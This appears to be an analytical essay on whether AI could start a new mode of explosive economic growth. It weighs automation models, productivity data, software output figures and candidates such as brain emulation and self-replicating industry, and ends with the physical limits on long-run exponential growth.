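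The formula behind the worked case gives a way to check this. Suppose machines take over a share m of the tasks that people now do, in unlimited amounts, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. If all tasks are equally important, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−m))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With m = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this gives the fourfold increase in the earlier table. The next table uses Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity of 0.3, and shows how much growth a year the change would produce.

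| Share of tasks machines take over | Output is multiplied by | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years | Yearly growth if it takes 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 7.2 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 72 | 15% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 720 | 25% | 6.8% |
| 100% | no limit | – | – |

If people still do a quarter of the tasks, the gain is sevenfold, a little below Besiroglu's range. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 16-fold, which is within that range. But the table also shows that the speed of automation matters as much as its completeness. A sevenfold gain is ordinary growth if it takes a century and very fast growth if it takes 30 years.

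Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 72% of the tasks people still did in 1950 between that year and 2023. By the formula, that pace gives growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the actual US rate. To take over 75% of the remaining tasks in 30 years, AI would have to automate tasks nearly three times as fast as past automation did.

Besiroglu expects AI to differ from earlier general-purpose technologies. Earlier machines each did a small part of a job, and factories had to change many other things before they could use them. An AI system that could do everything a person can would need fewer such changes. Computing power also grows much faster than a workforce. He expects there to be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of there being enough to automate the first 20%.

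Clancy doubts this because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks", none of which needs to be decisive. Crops and clinical trials take time. Some jobs leave too few written records for AI to learn from. Laws require licensed people to do certain work, and some customers will want a human teacher or musician. Other work is a contest, so better AI adds little overall when both sides have it, as with rival advertisers.

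Besiroglu accepts that some of these delays exist but thinks AI could shorten them. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year, or replace some of its experiments with simulations. This argument is reasonable for engineering but weaker for rules and customs, since more thinking doesn't by itself change a law. The Gradient mentions London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national median even though technology that could replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

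Besiroglu and Clancy define explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate, lasting a decade or more. If AI can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%. By the end of their discussion, Besiroglu considers anything from 25% to 75% reasonable.

Bottlenecks alone are therefore not enough to support the ordinary-technology view. Machines must also take over the remaining tasks slowly, or people must keep some essential ones. Jones places himself between the two sides. He thinks growth could accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

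### More code, but not much more software

Software is now the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has changed programming more than almost any other work. Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools on output, from the smallest unit of work to the finished product.

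| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Sets of changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain from AI is lost before the software reaches users, because people still review changes, decide what to build and prepare releases. The results are consistent with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and this human work. At that elasticity, an unlimited supply of half the inputs would raise output by just 26% if people didn't change what they did.

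Better tools haven't yet removed the bottleneck. The first generation of tools raised commits by 36% in the detailed estimates and releases by 10%. All three generations together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%, so a smaller share of the increase in commits now carries through to releases. This may change if AI takes over reviewing and testing, which are also largely mental work.

Demirer and colleagues also studied four large marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, although the increase varies a lot between marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving money without producing anything to download.

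### Productivity figures and forecasts

US productivity has picked up only modestly. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports faster growth within the quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%. But figures for single quarters are unreliable, and the bureau had just revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

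Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of this increase, because the period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause of the recent gains, along with greater efficiency and workers moving to jobs where they produce more. Productivity also grew faster in the decade after 1995, when computers and the internet spread through American business, than it has since late 2019.

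AI could still be raising productivity. If firms that use AI produce a fifth of all output and each has become 5% more productive, total productivity is 1% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is worth a great deal of money but is hard to detect in the national figures.

Forecasts made with this kind of arithmetic vary widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably change within ten years, about 5%, by the average saving on those tasks, about 14%. The result is roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti.

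The result depends on the inputs. If AI changed a fifth of all tasks and saved 35% on each, the total gain would be 7% over ten years, which is about Aghion and Bunel's figure. Both estimates are from 2024 and predate the coding agents that produced most of the gains in Demirer and colleagues' data. Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out any discoveries that AI might make.

Economists were uncertain about AI's effect on growth when the debate took place. In a survey that Clancy and Besiroglu cite, 20% of economic experts thought that AI developed over the following ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were unsure. The survey is now more than three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

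### Telling an ordinary technology from a new growth mode

Total output is a poor early test of which view is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people permanently keep 3% of tasks. Other measures should show which view is right sooner.

| What to watch | If AI is an ordinary technology | If AI starts a new growth mode | Record so far |
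|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | rises somewhat, then fades as adoption ends | stays far above past booms | 2.1% over the latest year |
| Releases compared with code | releases keep lagging | releases catch up | commits up 180%, releases up 30% |
| Share of income paid for computing | stays small | rises for many years | fell after 2000 |
| Capital's share of income | changes slowly | climbs towards 100% | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
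| Prices of care and other labour-intensive services | keep rising compared with goods | start to fall as machines do the work | have risen |

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether computers are about to produce explosive growth. If they were, productivity should be accelerating and capital's share of income should be rising. He concluded that a singularity was not near, but his data predate the current generation of AI.

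Income shares now look more favourable to the growth-mode view than they did then. The Tribune reports that labour's share of US business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is weak evidence on its own, because most of the rise in capital's share came before firms used AI widely, and high company profits could have the same effect. A fall of several points within a few years in the industries that use AI most would be harder to explain in other ways.

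A larger acceleration could be detected sooner. If productivity growth typically strays 1.5 percentage points from its trend in a given year, a lasting rise from 2% to 3% would take about nine years to distinguish from ordinary variation, while a rise to 10% would be clear within a year. The ordinary-technology view could therefore be modestly wrong for a long time before anyone could tell from the statistics, whereas a growth mode like Crawford's would be hard to miss once it had spread beyond the AI industry.

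## Other candidates, and the limits they all meet

AI that speeds up research is one proposed route to a faster growth mode. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson identifies what limited growth in each mode so far. Foragers ran short of new sources of food, and farmers ran short of good land. An industrial economy has enough land and can build machines quickly, but it can't quickly produce more skilled workers to run them. On this account, a candidate for the next transition has to remove a current limit on growth. The table applies this test to six candidates.

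| Candidate | Limit it would remove | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Time needed to raise and train workers | Not in principle |
| Self-expanding industry | Shortage of workers for factories and construction | Yes |
| Abundant energy | Cost and supply of energy | No |
| Engineered biology | Time that machines take to make copies of themselves | Not in principle |
| Settlement of space | Earth's supply of land, energy and materials | No |
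| Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit | Perhaps the difficulty of copying an organisation | Yes |

### Copies of human minds

Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to build a computer model that responds as the original would. Hanson calls such a model an "em" and describes a society of them in his book *The Age of Em*. Because an em is a computer file, the workforce could grow as fast as factories made computers. He expects such an economy to double every month or week. Wages would fall to the cost of running an em, and most humans would retire and live off their investments.

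For this to happen, renting an em must cost much less than a human subsistence wage. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. If speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, one em running at normal speed would need about 1.7 million of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, cutting the cost by a factor of a million would take 34 years. A faithful model would probably cost more, because the Fudan team gave each neuron too few connections and guessed the wiring from a coarse brain scan.

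Mapping a brain's real wiring is getting cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press thinks new methods could map a mouse brain for $100 million. At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

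A wiring map is still far from a working brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body in 2026. The brain model came from a 2024 study that gave every neuron the same electrical properties, because a map shows how many connections two neurons share but not how strong they are. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviews later demonstrations of this kind and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies".

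Asimov Press expects a human emulation within the next few decades. By then, AI may already do most human work. Emulation would remove the same limit on labour as AI would, so it is better seen as a second route to the same transition than as another transition.

### Factories that build factories

AI that could do office work would still need machines to build things. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all its work using existing technology. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, extra factories would stand idle without more workers. If factories could also build the robots that work in them, the economy could reinvest most of its output in copying itself.

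The industry that takes longest to reproduce its own equipment sets an upper limit on growth. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder defines an industry's payback time as how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other industries. If the longest payback time is T years, the economy can't grow faster than 1/T a year, so each doubling takes at least 0.69T years. If one essential industry had a payback time of one year, the economy could double at most once about every eight months.

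*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, starts instead from the profits on robots. A robot that earned 200% of its cost each year would pay for itself within six months. If owners continually spent that income on more robots, the number of robots would double about every four months. The next table compares this doubling time with Binder's estimates, including a faster one from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*.

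| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| US production methods of 2017, nearly all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| Same, but half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Same as the first, but without fossil fuels | nearly 2 years |
| Methods adapted to robot labour | 4 to 8 months |
| Robots bought only with robots' earnings, at a 200% return | about 4 months |

Even the slowest of these is about ten times as fast as the world economy's latest doubling. Such growth would need no new ideas.

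It would start more slowly, though. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years, and a shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. At that rate, building one for every American worker would take more than 300 years. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

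Physical work might also take much longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which physical work requires ten million times as much computing power. With computing power growing by 22% a year, machines take over physical work 80 years after office work. But Genewein and colleagues' figures for spending and prices imply that computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, which would cut the gap to 12 years. The factor of ten million is an assumption, so the example shows only that a long delay is possible.

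Some tasks may remain for people. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take just over four years. He expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then, but his estimate that production would keep doubling every year depends on their doing so.

### Energy, biology and space

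A cheap new source of energy would probably change the economy less today than coal did when it freed the economy from depending on land for its fuel. If energy makes up 6% of costs and becomes free, output would rise by less than 3%, using Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. This calculation leaves out the new uses people would find for free energy, but they would still run short of workers.

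Binder finds that energy would become the tightest bottleneck once robots had removed the shortage of workers, because power stations take so long to make up for the resources used to build them. Fusion or cheaper solar power, neither of which requires AI, could therefore speed up an automated economy far more than the present one.

Engineered biology could shorten the time that productive equipment takes to copy itself. Fruit flies can double their total mass in a few days. The Forethought paper suggests that industry could expand at a similar pace if people built useful robots that reproduced as quickly. Nobody has built such robots, and supplying a factory is much harder than feeding a fly. Fast reproduction also uses up resources quickly. A kilogram of flies that doubled every two days would outweigh the Earth within six months if it never ran out of food.

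Settling space would remove limits that the economy has not yet reached. Even a modest colony would need many skilled workers, so space travel alone would do little to speed up growth. It would matter more if automated industry outgrew the Earth's energy and materials. Robots would make settlement easier, but people could in principle do it without AI.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

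Another proposal comes from biology. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing interdependence between people and AI could lead to a major evolutionary transition like the one that produced complex cells. Humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI managed information, according to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025).

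Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that human–AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce as units and pass on their shared traits for natural selection to act on each pair as a whole. Everyday use of AI would not meet these conditions. One way to meet them would be to give every child an AI system derived from those the child's parents used. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate to the partner that controls information.

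Selection on families would be too slow to affect growth soon. If one kind of pair left 10% more descendants than the others each generation, it would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to rise from 1% of the population to half.

Companies could change faster. Rainey points out that companies compete but don't normally reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, the company's owners could copy the system, recruit new staff and start a similar company elsewhere. That might remove a limit on growth, because good management is hard to copy. But companies can copy software without becoming part of a new organism, so the economic gain doesn't depend on the evolutionary transition.

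### Growth without another transition

Perhaps none of these candidates will start another transition. The economist Robert Gordon argues that many of the great improvements between 1870 and 1970, such as running water and electric light, could happen only once, and that later inventions have changed daily life less. A shrinking population would also leave fewer people to do research. Growth could therefore slow to a fraction of a percent a year without any crisis.

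Others see a stable economy as a goal. The ecological economist Herman Daly argued that the economy takes materials from a finite natural world and returns waste to it, so beyond some size further growth does more harm than good. He wanted the population and the stock of physical goods to stay constant while knowledge and the quality of life improved. The economy could also decline if it uses up resources faster than they can recover.

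Gordon's kind of slowdown could happen without any agreement between countries, if new inventions weren't powerful enough to prevent it. Recent progress in AI makes that less likely than it looked a decade ago, but doesn't rule it out. Daly's stable economy would require countries to refuse growth they could have had. Binder doubts they would, because any country that allowed automated industry would soon become far richer and stronger than those that didn't. A stable economy chosen in advance would therefore need an international agreement and a way to enforce it.

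Growth must eventually slow in any case. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* argues on physical grounds that growth rates will be near zero in the long run. If civilisation lasted a million years and could grow quickly for only ten thousand, it would spend 99% of its history growing slowly or not at all.

### More economies than atoms

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* illustrates the limit with an economy that grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large. Light could cross only a small part of our galaxy in that time, and the whole galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support about three economies the size of today's.

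A lower growth rate would only delay the limit. At 1% a year, the economy would grow 10^70-fold in about 16,000 years, and at 0.1% in about 160,000. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds to readers who see no reason to care about such distant dates. He compares them with the billions of years that civilisation might last, and on that scale today's growth has only just begun.

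Energy would run short much earlier if its use rose in proportion to output. The table compares growth of 2% a year with a doubling every year, starting from an assumed current use of 20 trillion watts.

| Limit | Compared with today | Time at 2% a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all the Earth's land | 350 times | 300 years | 8 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,700 times | 460 years | 13 years |
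| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13 times | 1,500 years | 44 years |
| One of today's economies per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 times | 8,100 years | 233 years |

A transition that speeds up growth therefore makes the economy reach these limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year would need the Sun's entire energy output within a lifetime.

### How far value can outgrow matter

The obvious objection is that value can grow without using more matter, since a better medicine or song need not contain more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky discusses this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, reporting that some readers expected creativity to keep improving life without using more materials.

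The reply is correct for ordinary amounts of growth. If people used energy and materials a thousand times as efficiently, output could double ten more times without requiring more of either. That would allow another 350 years of growth at 2% a year. But efficiency can't keep improving forever, because keeping a person alive or a computer running takes a minimum amount of energy and material.

Suppose that value depends only on how people arrange matter, not on how much of it they have. A finite amount of matter and energy in a finite space still has only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. That number is vastly larger than 10^70, so there may be room for improvements nobody can now imagine. But one arrangement, or one sequence of arrangements over a given period, must be at least as good as all the others, and once people reached it, value could not rise further.

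Measured GDP could in principle keep rising forever despite this limit. As in Horii's model, it could grow as people moved their spending to newer goods, even if old goods eventually came back into fashion as new ones. But such growth would no longer mean that people were getting better off without limit. The reply therefore supports endless growth only in measured GDP, not in anything that depends on the physical state of the world.

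Expansion into space cannot sustain exponential growth either. Even if people travelled at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would rise only with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, the next doubling of that volume would take 260 years, and after 10,000 years it would take 2,600. Growth could continue for a very long time, but its percentage rate would fall towards zero. The accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

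Each transition that opens up new resources allows only a limited number of further doublings. A thousandfold increase in resources allows about ten, and a millionfold increase about twenty. Transitions can postpone the limits on growth, perhaps for many centuries, but no sequence of them can make exponential growth last forever.
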